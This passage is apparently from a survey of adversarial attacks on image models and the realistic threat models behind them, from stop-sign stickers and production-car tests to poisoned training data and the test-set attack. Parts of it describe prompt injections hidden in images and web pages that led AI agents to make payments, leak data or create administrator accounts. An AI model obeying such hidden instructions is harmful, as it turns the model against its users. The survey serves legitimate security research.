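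The difference in method may explain the difference in results. Schlarmann and Hein had full access to the model they were attacking and adjusted each photograph directly against it. Liu and Lao computed one general-purpose image and used a second program to transfer its effect to ordinary photographs, which partly erased the message. Schlarmann and Hein's photographs also worked on models that other developers had adapted from the same open model, but they describe attacks on models available only through a company's interface as an open challenge. The stranger in their scenario has no original to compare the photograph with, so it doesn't need to match one exactly. The attacker also doesn't have to start from a particular photograph and can discard any on which the attack fails.

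Putting text in an image can be a more practical attack than adding noise. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, found that text attacks had advantages over gradient-based attacks on large models and needed little computing power. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) describes text coloured to blend into photographs and reports tests on GPT-4-turbo without access to the model's inner workings. Such text can be made hard to see without using gradients.

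*Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification* (2026) describes an attack on AI image editors, a slightly different target from classifiers. The attacker adds a faint cue to a picture, and the editor turns the cue into a pattern of the attacker's choice. The pattern appeared in 65.43% of Gemini's edited pictures, up from 12.9% without the cue, and in 34.35% of GPT's, up from 7.76%. These averages include cues that were detected, so they do not measure how well invisible cues work on their own.

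Attackers have begun to use hidden instructions outside research, though the documented cases involve text rather than altered photographs. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to trick AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Three months later, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another company, Barracuda, had found fraudulent emails aimed at both human readers and their AI assistants. These attackers have a reason to hide the instructions from people, but they can do so with the layout of a page or email, without altering an image.

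Researchers produced the image versions reported in the same year. *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) describes a harmless-looking picture that could make AI coding assistants expose sensitive data. *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) describes a demonstration by the company DeepKeep in which a picture that looks blank makes a model create an extra administrator account. A blank picture has no content to preserve, so the attacker only has to avoid raising suspicion.

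### Altered pictures that innocent users pass on

In most attacks on image generators, the attacker submits the harmful request and is the only person who sees the result. Chen, Dong and Xie (2025), in *Mind the Trojan Horse*, propose getting other people to submit it. Some image generators accept a picture as a guide to style or content. The attacker puts slightly altered pictures online, and when innocent users download them and give them to such a generator, it produces sexual images. The users then blame the company that runs the service.

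This plan gives the attacker an unusually strong reason to hide the change, because users who notice something odd about the picture may blame the picture instead of the company. Users could also, in principle, compare the picture with other copies, since a popular painting has many online.

Chen and colleagues changed each harmless picture, by at most 8/255 per pixel, until the image encoder's output resembled its output for a sexual picture. The encoder is the part of the generator that turns a picture into a list of numbers. They needed full access to the encoder but not to the rest of the system, and many services use encoders that anyone can download.

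They tested five generators that make new pictures in the style of an existing one. When the generators followed an altered guide picture as closely as possible, an automatic checker flagged 77% to 95.8% of the results as unsafe, compared with 3.6% to 7% for unaltered guides. When the generators followed the altered guide a quarter as strongly, the highest rate was 21.7%. A program that shows shoppers how clothes would look on them produced flagged images in 83.3% of cases, up from 5.4% without the attack. The attack also worked on that program's public demonstration site and on Kolors, a commercial image service.

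Success fell when the researchers did not know the encoder. The checker flagged at most 29.3% of results, even with changes twice as large, which they concede might be noticeable. Preparing the pictures on a hardened encoder raised that share to as much as 73.6%.

The plan gives the attacker a reason to be subtle, but it does not strictly require the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original. Users who download a painting seldom compare it with another copy. The attacker can also upload a new photograph of a shirt without ever making the unaltered version public. The company has more reason than its users to investigate, and if it finds an unaltered copy, it can use a computer to subtract one file from the other and reveal even a change that no person could see.

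Chen and colleagues tested the technical steps of the attack but assumed that the social steps would work. They suggest that an attacker could buy search advertising to bring users to the altered pictures. They cite Google's decision in February 2024 to stop its image generator from generating images of people, after complaints about historical inaccuracies, as evidence that the public blames companies for biased output. That episode involved no altered pictures, and they report no case of anyone carrying out the full plan.

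The work gives a practical reason to study small changes. When the researchers gave the clothing program a hardened encoder, the share of images flagged under attack fell from 83.3% to 7.8%, close to the rate for unaltered pictures.

### Medical images altered for fraud

In a 2019 article in *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues raised the possibility of attacks on medical machine learning. For example, someone might alter a scan so that a model reports a disease the patient does not have, to support a false insurance claim. A doctor or an insurance reviewer may look at the scan, and visible tampering could expose the fraud.

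Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, discuss an attacker who alters a scan so that cancer is diagnosed as a benign condition, or the reverse. They argue that gaining access to the scan and altering it undetected takes considerably more effort than changing the patient's medical record, which achieves the same result. They also note that full knowledge of the model is hard to obtain, and cite a study in which attacks on image models succeeded at most 33% of the time without it and 100% of the time with it.

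Their reply is strongest against an outsider who has to break into a hospital's computers. A dishonest clinic already has access to its own scans. If an insurer's model checks the scan itself, changing the written record may not be enough, so the clinic would have a reason to alter the image. The insurer's reviewer sees only the submitted version, so it has to look genuine but need not match an original. The clinic might also submit another patient's scan, which would require no alteration and no knowledge of machine learning. An investigator who obtained the original file from the scanner could compare it with the submitted scan, but again could do so by computer.

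Raff and colleagues write that health institutions do not yet seem to suffer from such attacks. Criminals who target hospitals mainly use ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. This argument depends on how criminals currently make money, which could change if insurers let models approve claims without human review.

### Training images poisoned without visible signs

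The attacks on advertisements and scans happen after a model is trained. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the training pictures so that the finished model makes mistakes. A crude version attaches wrong labels to pictures, which a person who checks them can see. A subtler version alters the pictures so slightly that they still look normal and receive correct labels, but harm the model trained on them.

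The people who label the pictures are the most likely to notice an attack. They usually have no original for comparison, so an attacker who contributes new pictures can choose any that look natural enough to be non-suspicious. If the attacker instead tampers with an existing collection, the owner may have a clean copy to compare it with. Raff and colleagues recommend that owners attach a digital signature to each picture and its label. This code no longer matches if anyone alters the file, so it exposes even a change that nobody can see. An attacker can avoid this check by altering a picture before it reaches the labellers, but then needs a more powerful attack that works despite the correct label.

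Developers who collect pictures from the public have less control. Tramèr and colleagues point out that Adblock Plus gathered training screenshots for Sentinel from volunteers, and that a developer cannot tell whether a contributor is sending genuine or malicious samples. They did not test this risk.

Raff and colleagues judge that, for an average company, poisoning is unrealistic for attackers with little or partial knowledge of the model and impractical for those with full knowledge. Their evidence that poisoning often fails includes research on Fawkes and LowKey, where the people altering the pictures had to anticipate models that did not yet exist. An attacker who knows which model a company is about to train would have an easier task, so this evidence may not apply to every kind of poisoning.

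They also looked for documented poisoning attacks by people with little or partial knowledge of the model and found none. They excluded incidents that relied only on human effort, such as the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its Twitter conversations. Users got Tay to produce racist messages by writing to it openly, without hidden changes or gradients.

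## The stop sign: subtle stickers compared with removing the sign

Gilmer and colleagues say that a stop sign altered so that self-driving cars misread it is perhaps the most common scenario that papers use to motivate defences. These papers usually cite *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), in which the researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and got a classifier to label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The stickers were plainly visible and designed to look like graffiti.

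### One pattern for many views

As a car approaches a sign, its camera sees the sign from a changing distance and angle, so a pattern that fools a classifier in one photograph may fail in the next. Eykholt and colleagues therefore looked for a single pattern that worked across many pictures. Some were photographs from different positions and in different light, and others were copies that the researchers had cropped, brightened or distorted by computer. They searched for the pattern $\delta$ that minimises

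$$\lambda\|M\cdot\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\big[L(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta),\,t)\big].$$

The last term is the average loss over the pictures $x_i$, measured against the attacker's chosen label $t$. The function $T_i$ turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in each picture. The mask $M$ is 1 where the stickers go and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the pattern off the background and the rest of the sign. NPS penalizes colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The first term penalizes large changes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty, but the formula contains no norm bound, so a large change is allowed if it lowers the loss enough.

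To decide where the stickers should go, the researchers first let the pattern cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing only a few places. This showed where changes most easily misled the classifier, and they placed the stickers there. The method needs full access to the classifier.

The researchers built two classifiers. One, trained on American signs, labelled 91% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and the other, trained mainly on German signs, labelled 95.7% correctly. They photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They also filmed it with a smartphone on a car that started about 250 feet away and drove at up to 20 mph, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame.

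The American classifier labeled the sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions and in 84.8% of the frames from the moving car. The margin was sometimes narrow, as at 5 feet and 45 degrees, where its confidence was 37% for the speed limit and 31% for "stop". Similar stickers fooled the German classifier from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames. A poster that covered the whole sign and looked like a faded stop sign fooled the American classifier every time, but stickers in the style of "LOVE" and "HATE" graffiti worked from only 10 of the 15 positions. Four of their five failures were at 5 feet, the closest distance.

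Eykholt and colleagues call their changes "visible, but inconspicuous". They point out that a camera may not register a very faint change to a physical object, which limits how subtle this kind of attack can be. The stickers preserve the sign's content, and a passer-by who is used to graffiti may not find them suspicious, but nobody would mistake the sign for a clean one. Gilmer and colleagues say the altered signs don't fit the standard rules, unless one measures a change by the number of pixels it affects and sets a generous limit.

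### The dispute over detectors

The researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand, so the two classifiers did not have to locate it. With looser, partly random crops, the share of pictures that received the intended label fell to an average of 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The American classifier still gave a wrong label in 90% of cases, and the German one in 100%.

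Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected that no practical application needs a program that labels closely cropped pictures of road signs. A car needs a detector, which draws boxes around possible objects in a whole scene and labels the contents of each box. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published pictures and videos of the altered signs. Both detected these signs about as well as real ones, although they did worse when the sign was small.

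Lu and colleagues suggested several reasons for the difference. A detector's boxes rarely fit an object exactly, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box. A detector can also use the sign's surroundings, which cropping had removed from the classifiers' images. Those crops were only 32 by 32 pixels, so a small change may be enough to cause an error. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors are immune.

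*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) confirmed that Faster R-CNN reliably detected the original altered signs, but presented other examples that fooled detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues redesigned their stickers to hide a stop sign from YOLO v2, which divides a picture into a 19 by 19 grid and considers five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in all. It misses the sign only if the probability of "stop sign" falls below a threshold in every box, so the researchers minimised the highest of these probabilities.

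The new stickers hid the sign in 85% of video frames in the laboratory and 63.5% outdoors. A full-size poster hid it in 85.6% of laboratory frames and 72.5% of outdoor ones. The same poster hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of laboratory frames but only 40.2% of outdoor ones. Eykholt and colleagues report these effects at distances of up to 30 feet, which a car at 20 mph covers in about a second, so the results provide little evidence about the earlier part of its approach. They left tests on real autonomous vehicles to later work.

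Lu and colleagues were therefore right about the first stickers, but detectors were vulnerable too. The attacks that fooled them were no harder to see than those stickers. *ShapeShifter* (2018), which also fooled Faster R-CNN, calls its changes "overt". It says that a person would probably notice them, and that someone with training might even guess their purpose, but that neither would mistake the sign for anything else.

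### Stickers, a bag and a fallen sign

Gilmer and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction. The attacker can change the stop sign or its surroundings in almost any way, and the change doesn't need to be imperceptible. The paper mainly compares a subtle attack on the sign with knocking it over. It only briefly mentions covering the sign with a bag, but the same reasoning applies to all three methods.

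| | Stickers | Bag over the sign | Sign knocked over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Compute, print and attach a pattern | Cover the sign | Bring down the post |
| Knowledge of machine learning | Needed to devise the pattern | None | None |
| Changing light, distance and angle | Success varies between frames | Face hidden from every view | No upright sign in any view |
| Unknown model | Pattern may not work | Makes no difference | Makes no difference |
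| What human drivers see | A stop sign with marks on it | A covered sign | No upright sign |

Gilmer and colleagues do not measure the effort involved. The stickers' disadvantage would shrink if someone published a pattern that worked on many cars, because other people could then print it without understanding how it worked. The size of the disadvantage therefore depends on whether a pattern computed on one model also fools the models in real cars.

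### Tests on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the most extensive test of this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent models from the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. The cars' software was secret, so they used three published methods to compute sticker patterns on two publicly available detectors, then checked whether the patterns also worked on the cars. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector.

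The car recognised the altered sign on all three passes in 28 of the 30 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car, and one used the method of Eykholt and colleagues. That car still recognised every altered speed-limit sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the methods' inventors tried their patterns on unfamiliar research models.

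Wang and colleagues drove at no more than 5 mph in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, and counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign to the driver in time. They did not test whether a car would brake. Three passes are also too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally, since one that succeeds a third of the time would fail all three in about 30% of tests.

The researchers found a design feature that may explain some of the failures. In three of the four cars, the system kept a sign in memory until the car had passed it, even if the researchers showed the sign for one second and then hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a system, stickers have to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are $n$ such moments and the stickers work at each with independent probability $q$, they hide the sign with probability $q^n$, which is only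 35% for $q=0.9$ and $n=10$. A fake sign needs to be detected only once. If $q$ is instead the probability of detecting the fake sign at each moment, the attack succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^n$, which is 65% for $n=10$ even if $q$ is only 0.1.

When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some earlier attacks fell from about 50–90% to at most 6.6%, even when the attacker had full access to the model. However, memory does not explain their results with stop signs, because the car that missed the sign had a memory and the only car without one recognised the sign despite all six patterns.

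Later results also suggest that fake signs are the easier attack. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested an attack called DiffSign on the systems of two commercial car brands. DiffSign made the cars display a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs, with ten runs for each scenario. The attacker may have simpler options, though, such as a stolen speed-limit sign, which would presumably work too, or a store-bought T-shirt with a road sign printed on it.

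Much of the research still uses models that are not in any car. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) puts its pattern along the edge of the sign and tests it from various distances and angles, but it uses research classifiers and A4 prints, which are much smaller than real signs.

### Whether a fallen sign fools the model

Gilmer and colleagues write that knocking over the sign would be "100% successful" in "tricking" the model, and the quotation marks around "tricking" are their own. This figure is not comparable with the 84.8% for the stickers, because the paper's own formula counts an error when the model's label differs from the correct one. If a picture contains no stop sign, a detector that reports no stop sign is correct, so this attack produces no labelling error. A detector might also still recognise a sign that has fallen face up.

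The paper already addresses this objection. Its definition of the game equates the attacker's success with a labelling error, but it adds that if an attacker can reach the goal more easily without causing one, the game may be missing something important about the system's security. It cites the fallen sign as an example. The claim of perfect success is therefore best read as a joke with a serious purpose. Under the standard rules, a model that never misreads a stop sign would get a perfect score, even if anyone could make cars run through the junction by removing the sign.

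The verdict would change if the system's task were to decide whether a car must stop at this junction, because "no" may then be the wrong answer even when the sign is missing. Wang and colleagues use a similar measure, since theirs depends on whether the driver sees the warning in time. But hardening the image model would not help, because the picture no longer shows whether the car must stop. The car would need to get that information elsewhere or approach the junction carefully enough to manage without it.

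### Cars that have to cope with missing signs

Designers must build control systems that keep a car safe when it does not detect a stop sign, even if nobody attacks it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and detectors miss some normal signs. They also doubt the value of a classifier that resists tiny changes but recognises fewer unaltered signs.

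A system that safely handles a missing sign should also handle one that stickers hide from the detector, because the detector finds no sign in either case. It might not handle a fake sign or a stop sign that the model classifies as a speed limit sign, since these give the car false information. The argument from missing signs is therefore stronger against attacks that hide signs than against attacks that change or fake them.

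Maps can help with all of these cases. Waymo (2020), which operates driverless taxis, says its maps record stop signs and its cars compare what their sensors detect with the map. If a car finds that a road has changed, it can take another route and alert the rest of the fleet. Ferguson, Lo and colleagues' *Stop sign detection and response* (2018), a Waymo patent, describes checking whether a detected sign is at the location of a known stop sign. This check could expose a fake sign, though the patent does not prove that Waymo uses it.

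In describing its maps, Waymo does not explain what a car does when a mapped stop sign is missing. If the car follows the map, removing the sign has no effect, but if it treats the absence as a real change to the road, the attack might work. Digital Trends reported a test in which a Waymo prototype stopped in the right place at a junction in Tempe, Arizona, where the traffic lights had failed, and recognised a police officer directing traffic. This test is only partly relevant, because dark traffic lights and a police officer both indicate that something is wrong, whereas a missing sign may leave no trace.

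### Signs that people have taken down

Gilmer and colleagues note that the fallen-sign attack already happens "in the wild", and records of missing signs are easy to find. In February 1996, a lorry hit a car at a junction in Hillsborough County, Florida, where the stop sign was lying beside the road. The crash killed three 18-year-olds. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, a jury convicted three young people of manslaughter in 1997, and the judge sentenced each to 15 years in prison. They admitted stealing other signs but denied touching this one. An appeal court reversed the manslaughter convictions in March 2001 because of improper comments in the prosecution's closing argument, and prosecutors dropped the charges that May.

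It is still unclear who or what brought the sign down. The prosecution argued that the three defendants had pulled it up and fled when another vehicle came along. A defence expert believed that something had pushed it over, and a witness had seen a lorry reversing towards it the day before the crash.

The fallen sign did not cause a crash straight away. At least 11 trial witnesses had noticed it in the 24 hours before the crash and had not reported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life* (1997). CBS News' *A Question Of Roadside Justice* reported that new witnesses later swore it had been down for days. A lawyer for two of the defendants pointed out that other drivers had passed through the junction safely. An attacker who removes a sign cannot count on a crash, even if removal hides the sign from every driver and camera.

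Sign theft is also common. A Hillsborough County engineer told the Los Angeles Times that vandals or thieves had damaged, knocked down or stolen an estimated 25% of all the road signs ever put up in the Tampa area. In October 2026, thieves took nearly 80 signs from seven roads in a Tennessee county in one weekend (Rafferty, 2026, *Nearly 80 road signs stolen in Sumner County*). Replacing them cost close to $20,000, or about $250 each. Three months earlier, police in Ontario had asked for the public's help after someone stole a stop sign and left a junction unsafe (Renfrew Today, 2026, *OPP*).

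These cases confirm that removing a sign is easy and can be dangerous, but not that anyone does it to fool an automated car. The Florida defendants said they took signs "for a rush", and the victims there were in a car with a human driver.

### Traffic cones on driverless taxis

In 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel interfered with driverless cars in another way, disabling taxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two masked people who ran up to an empty car and put a cone on it. The car flashed its lights and would not move until someone removed the cone. The group had done this dozens of times over a few months, to cars from both Waymo and Cruise.

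The activists wanted people to notice, so an invisible attack would have been useless as a protest. One organiser told NPR, whose report KQED republished, that a cone disabling a car backed by billions of dollars was "a funny image that could captivate people". Fortune (2023) describes a video in which the group explained how to do it and asked people to make sure the car was empty first. The group ran the campaign before a state commission voted on whether to let the companies carry passengers around the clock.

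The cones may not have caused any labelling error either. Neither company would say why a cone stopped its cars. Ziwen Wan, a researcher who has studied open-source driving software, told NPR in the same report that designers make such cars extremely cautious because a safety violation would be very serious. If the car correctly detected an object on its bonnet and stayed still for that reason, the activists exploited its cautious design rather than an error by its image model, and a model better at recognising cones would not have helped.

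### What an attacker could gain from subtlety

The best argument for stickers is that they might stay in place for months, because drivers who see what looks like graffiti have little reason to report it. A missing sign is a hazard that somebody should report, although in the Florida case many people saw that a sign was down and did nothing for at least a day. One day may be enough for an attacker who wants a single crash, but someone who wants to cause errors repeatedly would have a reason to prefer stickers.

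An attacker who wants to avoid blame may be better off removing the sign than putting subtle stickers on it. The wind, a careless lorry driver or a bored teenager could also have knocked a sign down, and in one Florida case the cause was still in dispute after a full trial. Stickers in a computed pattern are evidence of a deliberate attack, and they remain at the scene for an investigator to find.

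Stickers also let an attacker single out automated cars. A missing sign endangers everyone who uses the junction. With stickers, human drivers still see a stop sign and stop, while a car that relies on its camera may not. This could suit someone who wants to discredit a driverless car company, or to harm a driverless car's passengers without alerting other drivers.

An attacker who chooses stickers over removing the sign needs a car that relies on its camera to recognise signs and has no attentive driver. In a car with driver assistance, the driver can still read a stickered sign, so removing it is more dangerous. A driverless taxi may already have the sign on its map. The pattern also has to work on a model that the attacker probably cannot inspect, and Wang and colleagues found that most patterns did not. The attack is still possible, since one car missed the stop sign on every pass, but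 it has fewer targets than the laboratory results suggest.

An attacker who wants only driverless cars to run the stop sign still doesn't need an invisible change. The stickers only have to leave the sign readable to people and look too ordinary to report, and the graffiti designs of 2017 were already meant to do both. Traffic cones can also target driverless cars without any computation, but they can only make a car stop, not keep it going.

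## Experiments with visible changes and unaltered images

An attacker who doesn't have to hide anything can alter an image heavily, or leave it unaltered and hope the model misclassifies it. Researchers have tried both in the laboratory, mostly on the same image datasets they use under the standard rules.

### The test-set attack

In the simplest attack, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model mislabels one. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test-set attack, after the pictures kept out of training and used to measure a model's accuracy. Every defence they surveyed was open to it, because each mislabelled some of those pictures.

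Suppose a model mislabels a share $e$ of ordinary pictures and the attacker draws pictures at random from the same source. The chance of at least one error in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-e)^n,$$

and the average number of tries needed is $1/e$. At an error rate of 2%, the attacker needs 50 tries on average. The chance of success passes one half at the 35th try and 95% at the 149th.

A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy shortens the attacker's search for an unaltered image that the model mislabels. If hardening raises the error rate from 2% to 4%, the attacker needs 25 tries on average instead of 50. The difference is much larger in Bunzel's comparison of CIFAR-10 models, where the most robust model mislabels 6.4% of unaltered pictures and the best ordinary model about 0.5%. The attacker therefore needs about 16 tries against the robust model and about 200 against the ordinary one. Gilmer and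 colleagues list eleven papers whose defences increased the test error, and point out that these models are more vulnerable to the test-set attack than models with no defence.

This calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that failed tries have no consequences. A seller who wants to get fireworks past a marketplace's classifier needs an error on fireworks, which the model may recognise better or worse than other goods, and photographs of the same rocket are not independent tries. The site might also ban the seller after one rejected upload. An attacker with a copy of the model can avoid a ban by testing pictures on it first and uploading only one that works.

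### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much these errors matter, and their paper prints his view separately. The others argue that a classifier that errs on a larger volume of possible inputs should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that the volume is irrelevant in most cases. For security, he thinks it matters more whether errors are easy to find, whether many models share them, and whether an attacker can reproduce them reliably.

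His example is the fast gradient sign method, which produces one altered image from each original image for a given step size. These altered images take up no volume in the space of all possible images, just as a point takes up no area on a sheet of paper, so random sampling would never find one. But an attacker can compute one directly, and it is very likely to fool an undefended model.

Some of Gilmer's earlier work, described in the 2018 paper, supports Goodfellow on this point. On an artificial dataset with many dimensions, an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model mislabelled fewer than one random input in 100 million. The test-set attack would take more than 100 million tries on average to find an error.

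The two sides seem to have different attackers in mind. Goodfellow's shortcut requires the gradient of the target model or of a substitute, which someone with only a camera and an upload button doesn't have. An attacker who finds an error by trial and error can normally get the same wrong label again by submitting the same file, but the error doesn't help with the next picture. Goodfellow recommends weighing ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often attackers are likely to appear. He considers it unrealistic to assume that they are always or never present.

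### Everyday objects and the "Not Hotdog" app

Gilmer and colleagues also looked for people who had fooled a real classifier without technical help. "Not Hotdog" is a popular smartphone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog, and it is reasonably accurate on ordinary pictures. The researchers searched Twitter for the app's hashtag and found users who had fooled it with objects such as a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

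These users presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning, and they did not know how the app's model worked. They pointed a phone at things and looked at the answer. Gilmer and colleagues regard the plain photographs, such as the one of the traffic cone, as test-set attacks. The dachshund is less like the model's usual inputs, but they consider the error similar in kind.

The tweets are not good evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because people are more likely to post a funny mistake than a correct answer. People also had little to gain from fooling the app, and its makers had little reason to defend it. Still, the examples show that untrained people can fool a deployed classifier with pictures they make no effort to disguise.

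### Lines and clutter on handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues then tested the hardened classifier of Mądry and colleagues, the best defence available for handwritten digits under the standard rules. An attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and despite many attempts nobody had broken the classifier within that limit.

The new test imitated someone who posts compromising pictures of another person and only has to keep the pictures' content recognisable. People must still be able to read a digit after the attack, so Gilmer and colleagues protected every pixel brighter than 0.7 and every pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of such a pixel. The attack could change the rest in any way.

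This background attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. The digits stayed readable, but the changes were enormous by any of the usual norms. A norm bound loose enough to allow them would also allow changes that turn one digit into another, so Gilmer and colleagues did not expect further progress under the standard rules to help against this attack.

The second, cruder attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle and, if the model still gave the right answer, tried another line. It required no knowledge of the model's parameters, design or training data, and the median number of queries before an error was six. If every line had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be roughly one in nine. In practice, the chance is probably much higher for some digits than for others.

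The pictures in this collection show pale strokes on an empty background, without the clutter of photographs, so the 0% may not carry over to a classifier trained on photographs. Gilmer and colleagues did not claim that it would. They expected the defence to fail, because its makers had designed it for changes of at most 0.3 per pixel and other researchers had already broken it with small changes measured by other norms.

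### Rotated and shifted pictures

Someone who holds a camera crookedly can rotate and shift a picture by accident. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured how much these changes impair a classifier. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width and height, which is three pixels for digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. A person can easily see a 30-degree tilt but will still recognise a tilted horse.

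They chose the rotation and shift in four ways. The first two were a single random choice and the most damaging of ten random choices. The third, a gradient search, started from a random choice and took 200 steps in whichever direction raised the model's error. The fourth, a grid search, tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each model still labelled correctly.

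| Model | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of ten | Gradient search | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| Digits, hardened | 98.7 | 88.0 | 51.2 | 81.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 80.2 | 58.3 | 19.4 | 33.2 | 6.0 |

Hardening the digit model against small pixel changes made it worse at classifying rotated and shifted images, mostly because of the shifts. When the grid search used only shifts, accuracy fell to 34.1% for the hardened model and 89.8% for the ordinary one, whereas rotations alone left both at about 71 or 72%. On CIFAR-10, the hardened model did slightly better than the ordinary one against the full grid, but both had very low accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues describe resistance to pixel changes and to spatial changes as "largely orthogonal".

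On all four models, the gradient search caused fewer errors than ten random tries, although it had full access to the model. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the model's error against the angle and the shift, they found many low peaks and flat stretches where an uphill search gets stuck. Testing the hardened digit model only with gradients would have given an accuracy of 81.2%, when the true figure was at most 1.2%. Trial and error works well for turning and shifting a picture because the attacker has only three numbers to choose, whereas changing single pixels involves thousands and requires the gradient as a guide.

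Cutting off part of the object does not explain these failures. In a separate test, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border around each picture so that no part of it could leave the frame. Accuracy still fell from 91.8% to 6.6% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 model trained on such pictures.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that any procedure that ignores the defender's model, such as drawing random lines, produces a fixed distribution of pictures, so the defender can train on samples from it. For rotation and shift, the benefit of training varied by dataset. Training on randomly rotated and shifted copies raised accuracy against the full grid of rotations and shifts from 26.0% to 95.8% on digits and from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy against the grid rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%, and accuracy on unmodified images fell by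 ten percentage points.

Engstrom and colleagues raised accuracy against the full grid to 98% on digits, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. They trained the model on the worst of ten random copies of each training image, then took a majority vote of its predictions on several rotated versions of each new image.

### Distortions that the defender did not expect

Defenders cannot train a model on changes that nobody has thought of yet, so Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested models on six kinds of change absent from the models' training. Four were new: fog, snow, a striped texture called Gabor noise, and changes to the numbers that a JPEG file uses to store a picture. The others were an elastic warp and a pixel change measured by the norm with $p=1$. People can easily see the larger versions of these changes, and Kang and colleagues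 justify using them by citing the 2018 paper.

These attacks are visible but use gradients. The snow attack, for instance, adjusts the brightness and direction of snowflakes until the model makes an error, rather than scattering them at random. Light snow adjusted this way caused more errors than heavy random snow, and random versions of the four new distortions did little harm. Expertise therefore helped much more here than with rotation.

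Kang and colleagues scored a model $M$ against an attack $A$ at six sizes $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_6$:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}.$$

$\mathrm{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy under attack, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy the researchers could reach by training a model against that attack. A score of 100 therefore means that a model not trained against the attack is as accurate under it as the best model that was. The overall score is the average over the six attacks.

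An ordinary model scored 14.0 against kinds of change it had not trained on. Training a model to resist changes of up to 4 brightness steps per pixel raised that score to 42.3 and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 86.7% to 83.9%. Raising the limit to 32 steps increased the model's score against the kind of change it had trained on from 72.1 to 88.1, but its score against unfamiliar kinds fell to 31.8 and its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 70.8%. Models trained to resist changes measured by straight-line distance did best against unfamiliar kinds, with a top score of 50.7 at an accuracy of 76.8% on unaltered images.

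Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences provide "little robustness to unforeseen attacks". That is a harsh summary, given that the score tripled, although even the best model scored only about half as high as models trained for each attack. Moderate hardening also protects against some visible changes. A developer who keeps increasing it to raise a leaderboard score may lose part of that benefit without noticing, because the leaderboard measures only small changes.

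Test results also depend on the size of the changes made to the images. One hardened model seemed to resist small elastic warps but failed on large ones. A researcher who tested only small warps would have concluded that the hardening carried over to elastic warping.

This problem is still open. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) assumes that new attacks will keep appearing after a developer has trained a model. It builds on hardening because that is the easiest existing defence to adjust to a different attack.

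### The bird-or-bicycle contest

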